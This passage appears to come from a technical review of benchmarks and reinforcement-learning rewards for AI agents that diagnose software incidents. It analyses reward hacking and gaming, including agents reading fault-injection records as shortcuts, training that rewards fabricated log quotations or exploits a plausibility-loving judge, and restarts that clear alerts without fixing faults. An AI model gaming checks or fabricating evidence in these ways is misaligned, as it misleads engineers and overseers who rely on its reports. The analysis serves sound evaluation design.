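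The disturbances *SREGym* adds to its test system work in a similar way. Clark and colleagues ran every problem with and without them. In the noisy runs, the software started two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. Diagnosis success fell by 10 to 11 percentage points for three of the four combinations of agent and model, and by 2 points for the fourth. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the target. In a quiet test system, this habit often leads to the right answer because the injected fault is the only thing wrong. Noise also makes actual diagnosis harder, so losing that shortcut explains only part of the drop.

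Comparing scores on public and held-out tasks can reveal memorised answers, but the headline score of *ITBench-AA* combines its 40 public and 19 private tasks. Even separate scores would be imprecise with so few tasks. If each task counted as either solved or unsolved and a model solved about half, a gap of up to about 27 points between the two groups could be due to chance.

In *SREGym*, Clark and colleagues use problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench alongside new problems with similar faults, which allows a rougher comparison. The table shows diagnosis success without added disturbances.

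| Agent and model | Older problems (34) | New problems with similar faults (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 81.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Three of the four did better on the new problems, so there is no clear sign that they had memorised the older ones. But the groups of problems also differ in their applications and components, and if the new problems are easier, that could hide an advantage from memorisation. A better comparison would pair each public case with a private one of the same fault type and similar difficulty.

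Finally, the builder can review what an agent saw just before it first named the recorded cause. Software can flag any tool response that contains an injector's name, and a person can check whether the agent used it. But an agent may read such a record early and name the cause only after collecting proper evidence. With a snapshot, the builder can delete the record from the stored responses and run the investigation again several times. If the agent still consistently finds the fault, it did not need the record.

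## How should the checks be combined into a training reward?

Reinforcement learning uses grades to change a model's behavior. The model attempts an incident several times, a program turns each attempt's grade into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. During a test, a model might open an injection record such as "payments-low-memory-test" once or twice by chance. If doing so earns a reward in training, the model can learn to look for such records every time.

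Several recent projects train diagnostic models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of reports on the same incident, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Reports with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This repetition amplifies grading errors. Suppose 2% of a model's reports contain an invented technical phrase that makes the judge give them 1 when they deserve 0, while all other reports correctly earn 0.5. In a one-off test, the error raises the average score from 0.49 to 0.51, which would rarely change a ranking. As a crude model of training, suppose each round scales the frequency of each kind of report in proportion to its reward. The odds that a report contains the phrase then double every round, and after ten rounds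 95% of reports contain it. The average reward has risen to 0.98, but the average deserved score has fallen to 0.02. Real algorithms take smaller steps, but they also make the phrase more common.

### Four reports under two rules

The next table gives scores for the cause, quotations and narrative in four reports on the payments incident. The narrative scores assume a judge that rewards plausibility, which is a common error.

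| Report | Cause | Quotations | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and supported: blames the lowered limit and quotes the configuration change and the "OOMKilled" status | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right and unsupported: blames the lowered limit and quotes nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong with genuine evidence: blames checkout for overloading payments and quotes real timeouts | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and fabricated: blames cart and quotes invented log lines | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

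A weighted sum could give 40% of the reward for the cause, 30% for the quotations and 30% for the narrative. A gated rule could use the same weights but add the narrative's share only if the cause and the quotations both pass.

| Report | Weighted sum | Advantage | Gated rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 0.97 | +1.58 | 0.97 | +1.57 |
| Right and unsupported | 0.46 | −0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
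| Wrong with genuine evidence | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Wrong and fabricated | 0.24 | −1.18 | 0.00 | −1.19 |

The weighted sum scores the report with the wrong cause and genuine evidence above the one with the right cause and no support, so training would discourage the correct answer more strongly than the wrong one. Raising the weight of the cause above about 44% and splitting the rest equally would correct this order, but fabrication would still be rewarded. On an incident the model never solves, a fabricated report would earn credit for its narrative, while an honest report that the cause was not found would earn almost none. Training would then teach the model to write more convincing falsehoods. Under the gated rule, both reports earn zero.

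The gated rule has a different flaw. Suppose a report names the right cause and quotes ten log lines, nine of them exactly, but writes 500 ms instead of 5000 ms in the tenth. If one altered quotation fails the check, this report scores only 0.40. If the check only looks for false quotations, the report that quotes nothing passes and scores 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.76. The weighted sum handles this pair better because it can give partial credit for the share of quotations that match, so the careful report scores 0.94.

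The quotation check should therefore require the evidence that separates the recorded cause from its strongest rival, such as the configuration change. It should fail a report that invents evidence, but not one that gets a minor detail wrong. A gate also increases the effect of errors in the answer key. If checkout has a real defect that nobody recorded, a report that finds and explains it can score at most 0.30 under the gated rule, compared with 0.60 under the weighted sum.

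### When every attempt earns the same reward

Gating also makes rewards sparse. If a model passes both gates in 5% of its attempts, the chance that none of eight reports passes is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the narrative score has no effect in about two-thirds of groups. Under a stricter rule that gives no reward unless both gates pass, every reward and advantage in those groups is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Groups of 32 reports would reduce the share with no passing report to 19%, but would require generating and scoring four times as many reports.

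Partial credit does not always solve this. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose synthetic failures in AI training jobs. A program awarded partial credit for the fault code, calculated values and corrected settings. On the harder tasks, 60 steps of GRPO raised the average score only from 0.309 to 0.325. Training on 1,200 worked answers raised it to 0.828, and adding GRPO afterwards brought it to 0.830.

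After training on the worked answers, the model tended to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that it had not fully mastered, three attempts earned identical scores. Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that this left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. They used one small model, one training run per method and a deliberately modest amount of reinforcement learning. It makes sense to start with demonstrations where they are available, then check whether repeated attempts still earn different rewards before starting reinforcement learning.

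*ThinkFL* (2025) trains small models to rank suspects in microservice failures. When reciprocal rank was the only reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's reward stayed at about 0.38, while the 8-billion-parameter model's reward and response length both fell. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a falling reward looks more like failed training, since reward hacking usually means that the reward rises without a real improvement.

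### Rewards that other projects use

*ThinkFL* replaced reciprocal rank with a score that falls evenly as the true cause moves down the list. It added a score for the route of the investigation and subtracted a penalty for duplicate suspects and for suspects absent from the agent's reasoning path. The penalty is a simple check against unsupported answers. The route score is less convincing because it increases with path length when the true cause never appears in the path, so an agent can earn extra reward by prolonging a failed search.

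The printed rank formula also has a flaw at the bottom of the list. If the lowest rank that counts is 5, with ranks starting at zero, a true cause at rank 5 earns 0 while one at rank 6 earns 0.2. This would hardly affect a model under test, but a model could learn to exploit the difference during training.

*OpsAgent* (2025) uses a weighted sum. A correct diagnosis earns 5 points and an incorrect one earns none, and a judge adds 0 to 5 points for consistency, clarity, relevance and rationality. If accuracy has less than half the weight, a well-written wrong answer can earn more than a badly explained right one. The system solved 16.5% of its *OpenRCA* test cases with this training and 12.8% without it, a difference of about five cases out of 133. The comparison does not show whether the judge's score helped, because it removed all of the training, including the reward for accuracy.

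Two other projects reward more than one part of the answer. *ORACL* (2026) rewards matching the affected pods and identifying the root cause, and penalizes missing too many true causes. *GraphTracer* (2025), which traces failures in groups of AI agents, rewards naming the faulty node and giving a path close to the recorded one. The path term provides partial credit when exact matches are rare but, like other path scores, it is weak if a model can guess the path from a map.

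*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* comes closest to a gated rule, though it trains on preference pairs instead of a numerical reward. In some pairs, the choice depends on partial credit, which gives one point each for the component and the fault type, and one point for a start time within 60 seconds or half a point for one within 300 seconds. The reviewing model described earlier then acts as the gate by keeping fabrications that score well from becoming examples to follow.

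### Did a 14-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5?

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to decide what a diagnostic system should inspect next, while separate agents run the diagnostic commands and carry out repairs. The training data came from 23 AIOpsLab tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. At each point in an investigation, the model proposed four possible next steps, and GRPO compared them.

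The reward for each step was a weighted sum. The reasoning behind the next instruction and the choice of where to look counted for 30% each. The summary of the previous step counted for 15%, the type of action for 10%, valid formatting for 10% and suitable confidence for 5%. A language model judged everything except the formatting. No part of the reward compared the final diagnosis with the injected fault.

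AIOpsLab's own grading then gave these results on 63 held-out tasks:

| Task (number) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14B model before training | 14B model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether there is a fault (22) | 54.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component (22) | 40.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Analyse the root cause (12) | 8.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the system (7) | 57.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
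| All (63) | 41.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% |

The headline scores, 42.9% and 41.3%, differ by one task (27 against 26). Each comes from a single run, and five runs of the untrained system on the full benchmark ranged from 31.4% to 41.9%, so the difference means little. Claude also ran in a simpler agent program, so the scores compare two systems rather than two models.

The choice of tasks also favoured the trained model. Fifteen of the 63 tasks had fault types from the training set and were included because Claude had failed them. Claude solved 26 (54%) of the other 48, whose fault types were new. The trained model would be ahead on these 48 only if it had solved none of the 15 with familiar fault types.

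Most of the gain came from detection. According to Yang and colleagues' list of tasks, only two of the 22 held-out detection tasks have no injected fault, so a baseline agent that always answered "yes, there is a fault" would score 90.9%, the same as the trained model. The trained model may have done the same, though the matching score doesn't prove it.

A repeated test gives better evidence that training helped. On the 37 tasks that Claude had failed, the average over five runs rose from 24.9% to 33.5%, and the root-cause score rose from 7.3% to 29.1%. The score for locating the component fell again, from 26.2% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward's emphasis on successful detection, but their reward formula has no detection term. A more accurate explanation is that judged steps did not reliably lead to the right component.

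### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, and process supervision rewards the steps that lead to it. In the best-known comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained one model to grade math solutions using human labels for each step, and another using only whether the final answer was correct. Each grader then picked the best of many attempted solutions to each test problem. The step-level grader's picks were right on 78% of the problems, and the answer-level grader's on 72%. The researchers used the graders only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

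Step rewards are harder to get right for incident diagnosis than for mathematics. A mathematical step is usually valid or invalid on its own, but the value of reading the cart service's logs depends on what the agent already knows. Several routes can also lead to the same diagnosis. In *AOI*, the judge compares the type of each action with the one in a recorded successful run, so a sensible alternative may lose marks.

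A reward for the answer alone gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful investigation. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) argues that judging steps without knowing the outcome is inefficient, because the grader has to criticise everything that could be better instead of what affected the result. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step and answer scoring by estimating the probability that each step breaks or repairs the reasoning. The same grader can then learn from a small number of labelled steps and a larger number of final answers.

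*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to incidents. It compares a reward for naming the right component with rewards learned from rankings of whole investigations, some of which also account for the accuracy of the causal path. The paper reports that including the path was valuable. However, language models judged both the component and the path, so the learned rewards could inherit the judges' errors.

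With injected faults, the grader can give process credit only to correct answers, as Kwok and colleagues did when they trained a model on data-pipeline faults. In the payments incident, an agent that named the lowered limit would get extra credit for having opened the configuration file, while an agent that blamed cart would get none for opening it. This keeps right answers ranked above wrong ones, but doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. A small reward for evidence that rules out a plausible cause could help there, provided it always stays below the reward for a right answer.

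### Testing a diagnosis by repair

A grader can avoid judging prose by letting the agent repair the system and then checking whether the repair works. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth, listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference) does this with a benchmark called TraceRoot. The agent reads structured logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then reruns the failing operation from end to end, with no language-model judge.

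Six models each attempted five incidents. The three with reasoning enabled repaired all five, while the three without it repaired only one each, mainly because they never finished. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference on these incidents, but it does not show that reasoning was the cause, since the models may differ in other ways. The test also cannot rank the three models with perfect scores. With 95% confidence, a model that repairs all five incidents could still fail on up to 45% of similar ones, and a model that repairs only one could succeed on up to 66%.

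C and Yashwanth say that evaluators who grade reports cannot see a failure to finish, which is true if they grade only the reports they receive. Scoring a missing report as zero would lower the benchmark score, but it would not distinguish an unfinished investigation from a wrong diagnosis unless the benchmark also recorded the reason.

A successful repair is also weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it seems. *SREGym*, by Clark and colleagues, grades diagnosis and repair separately. The next table, calculated from the published success rates, gives the results for the agent Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without added disturbances.

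| Share of runs | Repair succeeded | Repair failed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 54.8% | 6.7% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 23.7% | 14.8% |

A wrong diagnosis preceded 30% of the successful repairs. The share was between 16% and 32% for the other three combinations of agent and model. A reward based on repair alone would have reinforced those wrong diagnoses. However, agents submitted their diagnosis before attempting the repair, so some may have worked out the cause later. Stratus with Claude averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Asking for an updated diagnosis after the repair would separate agents that learned the cause from those that found a fix by chance.

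A restart is the simplest way to clear an alert without fixing its cause. If the payments service had a memory leak, restarting its containers would empty their memory, and checkout would work until the memory filled up again. In a subtler *SREGym* problem, services give up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, so a brief overload sets off a flood of retries that continues after the overload ends. A restart could stop the flood but leave both settings in place for the next overload. A cleared alert is therefore weak evidence that the fault was fixed, as in the ITBench problems that repeated restarts can "solve".

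The repair test should therefore last long enough for the fault to return. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic running in its 20 tasks and checks that the system stays stable and that the repair is safe. The grader can test the diagnosis itself by applying only the change it implies to a fresh copy of the broken system. For the payments incident, that means restoring the old limit and running normal traffic. Kubernetes may restart containers when it changes a limit, so restarting a second copy without changing its limit would show whether the limit made the difference.

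A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong, either. In *SREGym*, between 11% and 32% of correct diagnoses were followed by a failed repair. Agents in *SRE-Marathon* often found the faulty component but almost never completed the repair while the fault was still active, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. A training reward should therefore score the diagnosis and the repair separately. Otherwise, if an agent correctly identifies the memory limit as the cause but mistypes the new value, training would discourage the correct diagnosis.

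*OpsAgent* uses repair to test diagnoses in production, where there is no known injected fault to compare them with. If the repair succeeds, the report counts as confirmed, and if it fails, the system investigates again. This is reasonable for closing an incident, but if the system also learns from confirmed reports, it could learn from a wrong diagnosis that a restart appeared to confirm.

### Which checks should stay out of the reward?

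After a model is trained on a check, its score on that check may rise because it diagnoses faults better or because it has learned to exploit the check. An independent test can help tell which. Suppose the judge used in the reward passes 60% of reports before training and 85% afterwards, while engineers who grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts pass 55% and 57%. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from exploiting the judge.

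*AOI* shows the value of such a test. The reward came from a judge's scores of the model's steps, and AIOpsLab's own grading was kept separate. That grading showed that the model had become worse at locating faulty components, which the judge's scores alone would not have shown.

If a good check is left out of the reward, the model gets no direct training on what that check measures. The best candidates for the reward are checks that a program can run exactly and with little compute, such as matching the component, fault type and quotations. Evaluators can reserve the altered snapshots, a judge from another developer and a sample of engineers' grades for testing. They should also test on new incidents, since a model could memorise the answers to the training cases and pass every check on them.

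The independent test must also not be used to make decisions during training. If a team compares 20 versions of a model on the reserved incidents and keeps the best, it has partly fitted the model to those incidents, even though they never supplied a reward. To prevent this, Sagtani and Garg left one set of tasks untouched until the final comparison and decided in advance how they would describe the result. They treated another test set as merely descriptive because they had already looked at it in a pilot. On the untouched set, reinforcement learning after training on the worked answers added 0.33 points out of 100 on the main task groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.68.

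Before training starts, the team should also try to earn the reward without diagnosing anything. In an early version of Sagtani and Garg's tasks, the prompts leaked the answers, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score. After they removed the leaks, the same rule scored 0.296. If they had trained a model on the early version, it could have earned full reward by learning the keyword rule.

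## How far do scores carry over to other systems and real incidents?

An agent can do well on incidents its developers held back and still do badly elsewhere, because the held-back incidents usually come from the same application and list of faults as the ones used in development. Evaluations differ in the system, the mix of faults, how precisely the first complaint describes the problem, whether the agent can read source code, and how a live fault unfolds in a given run. Any of these differences can change the same agent's score. For example, an agent that relies on the "OOMKilled" status to diagnose the payments incident would lose its best clue in a system that doesn't record container status.

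### A different system or a different mix of faults

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three very different systems that *OpenRCA* combines. A fault may show up as a database's on/off flag in the telecom system, as a burst of log messages about freeing memory in the bank, or as status codes on calls between services in the online shop. The telecom system has no logs, so an agent that begins every investigation by searching them would have nothing to search there.

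The mix of faults matters as much. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses in real incidents in its recommendation and ranking systems. The agent named the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases, but the rate depended on the kind of cause.

| Kind of cause | Exact cause found | Useful direction found |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
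| Code defects and deployments | 40% | 54% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% |
| Rollouts of experiments | 25% | 36% |

If 80% of a company's incidents came from infrastructure and 20% from experiments, these rates would give an overall score of 49%. With the proportions reversed, the same agent would score 31%. Readers can redo this calculation for their own incidents if a benchmark publishes results by fault type, but they have to assume that the agent handles each fault type as well on their system as on the benchmark's.

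### The overall winner and the best method for one system

Benchmarks rank methods by an overall score, but an operator has to choose a method for one system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, tested how well the overall score guides that choice. They ran 16 methods, none of them a language-model agent, on 778 cases from *OpenRCA*, *RCAEval* and PetShop, a benchmark of one application under four traffic scenarios. Ten were published methods, three were simple rules the researchers added, and three were baselines supplied with PetShop.

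The researchers divided the cases into 11 subsystems, each an application, a deployment or a traffic scenario. For each subsystem, they picked the method with the best average on the same benchmark's other subsystems, then checked whether it was also best on the subsystem they had left out.

| Methods in the comparison | Subsystems where the overall winner was not the best | Largest loss in score |
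|---|---|---|
| Published methods only | 3 of 11 | 12.5 points |
| All methods | 9 of 11 | 37.5 points |

The two largest losses both come from PetShop scenarios with only eight cases, so they amount to just one case and three cases. *RCAEval* provides firmer evidence because it has 125 cases per application. One of the simple rules had the best average across two applications (82.8%, against 79.2% for the published method BARO) but scored only 28.0% on TrainTicket, where BARO scored 56.0%.

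Hu and colleagues also compared the size of each lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across subsystems. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads larger than their spread held on every subsystem, while six of the eight leads smaller than their spread reversed on at least one. This is partly arithmetic, since a lead that varies little relative to its size will rarely change sign. The comparison also failed to predict which leads would hold on a new subsystem. When the researchers left one subsystem out of the calculation, the higher-ranked method of a pair did worse on that subsystem in 4 of 19 choices where the lead exceeded its spread and 4 of 17 where it did not. An operator therefore still has to test the candidates on the system that will use them.

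Recording more metrics can change a result. The second release of *RCAEval* covers the same applications with new faults and adds disk metrics. BARO's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 14.4% on one application and from 84.8% to 6.7% on another, because it ranked the database's disk activity first in most cases, whatever the fault. The true cause was still among its top three candidates in 88% of cases on the first application and 96% on the second.

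The choice of input file had a similar effect. For two of its applications, *RCAEval*'s first release contains two metric tables per case, and its software doesn't read the one its documentation describes. On one application, the published method CIRCA beat another, RCD, by 31.5 points with the documented table but lost by 9.6 points with the table the software reads. Readers can rarely check for such problems. Hu and colleagues could inspect the releases of 21 papers, and none included every method's answer to every case.

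Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions to benchmarks built on fixed telemetry files and caution that interactive agents may behave differently.

### Vague complaints and missing source code

*ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, has 1,079 tasks on a live online shop with 19 services. The tasks vary in how specific the agent's starting information is, from an alert on checkout's error rate to a customer's complaint that "the site is slow". They also vary in how long a failure goes unnoticed and how many faults overlap, and some have no fault. The team comes from Columbia University, Cornell Tech and Traversal, the company that sells diagnostic software and criticised *OpenRCA*'s labels.

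According to Traversal's summary, the best of five frontier models found every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations.

Removing the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Traversal concludes that telemetry alone is often insufficient. That is plausible, but some of the drop could also come from models no longer seeing the injected fault in the code, if any faults are as conspicuous there as the three-second sleep in *Cloud-OpsBench*. Comparing the drop for faults that are visible in the code with the drop for those that are not would separate the two explanations.

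Traversal, which developed *ORCA-Bench*, calls it one of the public evaluations most faithful to production. It also reports near-perfect agreement between the benchmark's automated scoring and human judges, but the summary gives no agreement figure. Traversal argues that agents would do even worse in production, partly because real systems are larger and agents in the benchmark handle one incident at a time.

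*ORCA-Bench* also gives a reason its test is harder than some real work: its agents have no past incidents or local knowledge to draw on, while some companies supply both. At Meta, incidents in which engineers used the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation in groups that had written diagnostic procedures for it, but only 0–10% less in groups that had not. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the groups may also differ in staffing and in the incidents they face, but the gap suggests that local knowledge helps.

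### When the same fault unfolds differently

Repeating a live test averages out differences in how the fault unfolds, although Wang and colleagues note in *Cloud-OpsBench* that the agents may still see different observations. With only a few repeats, the measured success rate depends heavily on chance. If an agent solves a fault in 60% of live runs, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time and all fail 6% of the time. The standard error of the success rate is 28 percentage points with three runs and 10 points with 25.

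A snapshot removes this source of variation, but it may capture an unusually mild or severe version of the fault, which would affect every agent's score. An evaluator can reduce this risk by injecting the fault several times and recording each result. Each model still needs repeated attempts at the same snapshot because it may investigate differently each time, which is a good reason for the three attempts per incident in *ITBench-AA*.

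### Separate scores for answers and process on 66 real incidents

*JustDiag!* tests its diagnostic system on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. Each incident comes with metrics and a reference account by reliability engineers. GPT-5.4 gives every diagnosis two scores out of 100. The outcome score compares the final diagnosis with the reference. The process score averages five marks for how well the system's record of its investigation handles evidence, alternatives, contradictions, traceability and uncertainty.

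| System | Outcome score | Process score | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JustDiag!* | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62 of 66 |
| Same system without the justification steps | 51.0 | 44.0 | 65 of 66 |
| RCAgent | 44.3 | 9.5 | Not applicable |
| Flow-of-Action | 42.8 | 9.3 | Not applicable |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. RCAgent and Flow-of-Action are outside systems not built to produce this kind of record, so their low process scores don't prove that they investigated badly. If the two sets of results are independent, the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 13.8 points for the outcome gain, which includes zero, and 2.0 to 11.0 for the process gain. Comparing the systems incident by incident would probably narrow both intervals.

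Two of the incidents show why both scores are useful. In one, a flood of connections overwhelmed a host. The system's leading explanation matched the reference, but the system left the case open because it still needed one check to rule out a rival explanation. The version without the justification steps closed the case and identified the disk as the cause.

In the other case, the engineers attributed the incident to a burst of network traffic that exhausted the host and overloaded its processor. The system closed the case with "disk write saturation" as the cause, after checking every claim behind that explanation and finding no important conflicts. The paper presents this as an example of clean closure, but the system's answer differs from the engineers' account, so clean closure doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

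The paper describes the system's greater willingness to leave cases open as calibrated. Showing this would require comparing the accuracy of the leading explanations in open and closed cases, but the system marked only three cases as stalled.

### Why real incidents lack a firm answer key

*JustDiag!* calls its reference accounts "silver" because many real incidents have no fully objective or fully observed cause. The judge is told that the reference may be wrong and is allowed to give some credit for a well-supported diagnosis that differs from it. This is fairer to the agent, but it makes the score depend more on the judge.

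Scores are hard to carry over to real incidents partly because those incidents often have several contributing causes. Suppose the payments incident had been real, and an engineer lowered the memory limit, a reviewer missed the mistake, and a sale doubled the traffic that afternoon. If any one of these had not happened, customers might have noticed nothing, so engineers could reasonably disagree about which was the root cause. In an injection test, the experimenter changes one thing and holds the other conditions steady, so the root cause is known. If the label might be wrong, the experimenter can check it by injecting the fault again.

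Engineers may also disagree about the cause when they know the repair, as the two experts on the mining trucks did. According to Ghosh and colleagues, if undoing a software change doesn't restore service, the change may still have contributed, but it is less likely to be the only cause.

A postmortem mixes what responders knew during the incident with what they learned later. Public postmortems, such as those in *CloudIR-Bench*, contain only what the provider chose to publish. By the time anyone tests an agent on the incident, the telemetry may have expired and permissions may have changed. A fair replay needs to include the original alert and saved tool responses and withhold the postmortem, but it will still lack any evidence that nobody saved.

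Meta's evaluation leaves out cases that lack a reliable reference or enough recorded evidence. This avoids grading agents against doubtful answers, but it makes the 45% hard to apply to all incidents. If 70% of incidents qualified, for example, the agent could have identified the exact cause in anywhere from 32% to 62% of all incidents, depending on how it did on the rest. The excluded incidents may well be harder, since engineers could not settle their causes.

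The evaluation also gives separate credit for pointing in a useful direction, which the agent did in 60% of cases. A report earns this credit by using current evidence to narrow the search to the right subsystem or mechanism, and a broad guess earns none. The measure suits incidents whose exact cause nobody can establish.

Real faults can sometimes have a more reliable answer key. For part of *DataTrace*, Kwok and colleagues search public code repositories for past repairs and keep a case only if they can reproduce the symptom in the version before the repair but not in the version after it. This confirms that the repair removes the symptom, but the method works only for faults that someone fixed in code and that another team can reproduce.

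### What injected faults leave out

Many tests inject one fault into the application layer of an otherwise quiet system. Clark and colleagues designed *SREGym* to include more production conditions, such as hardware and operating-system faults, unrelated disturbances, and failures involving several events. The agents' end-to-end results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so a score on application faults alone could be badly misleading about how an agent handles other kinds.

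Some of these failures need careful staging. To create the flood of retries described earlier, the benchmark sends 3,000 requests per second to a hotel-booking application and briefly overloads its processors. The flood continues after the overload ends, so an agent that looks only for a current fault in a component may find none. Another problem has two independent faults at the same time. One stops a monitoring service from starting, and the other breaks user requests, which the agent has to recognise as more urgent. Agents tended to only partly explain such combined failures.

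Even an elaborate benchmark contains only faults that its builders thought of and knew how to create. Some real incidents also involve systems that a test shop may lack. Meta's agent, for example, did worst on experiment rollouts, and diagnosing those requires a history of which users received which version and when. A benchmark can test this only if its builders simulate an experiment platform and its records.

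Most scores also don't account for how long a diagnosis takes. Meta's agent reached its final conclusion after a median of about 15 minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that an experienced engineer may be faster on a familiar failure. In an untimed test, a correct answer gets full marks even if it arrives too late to be of much use in a real incident, after the engineers have restored service.
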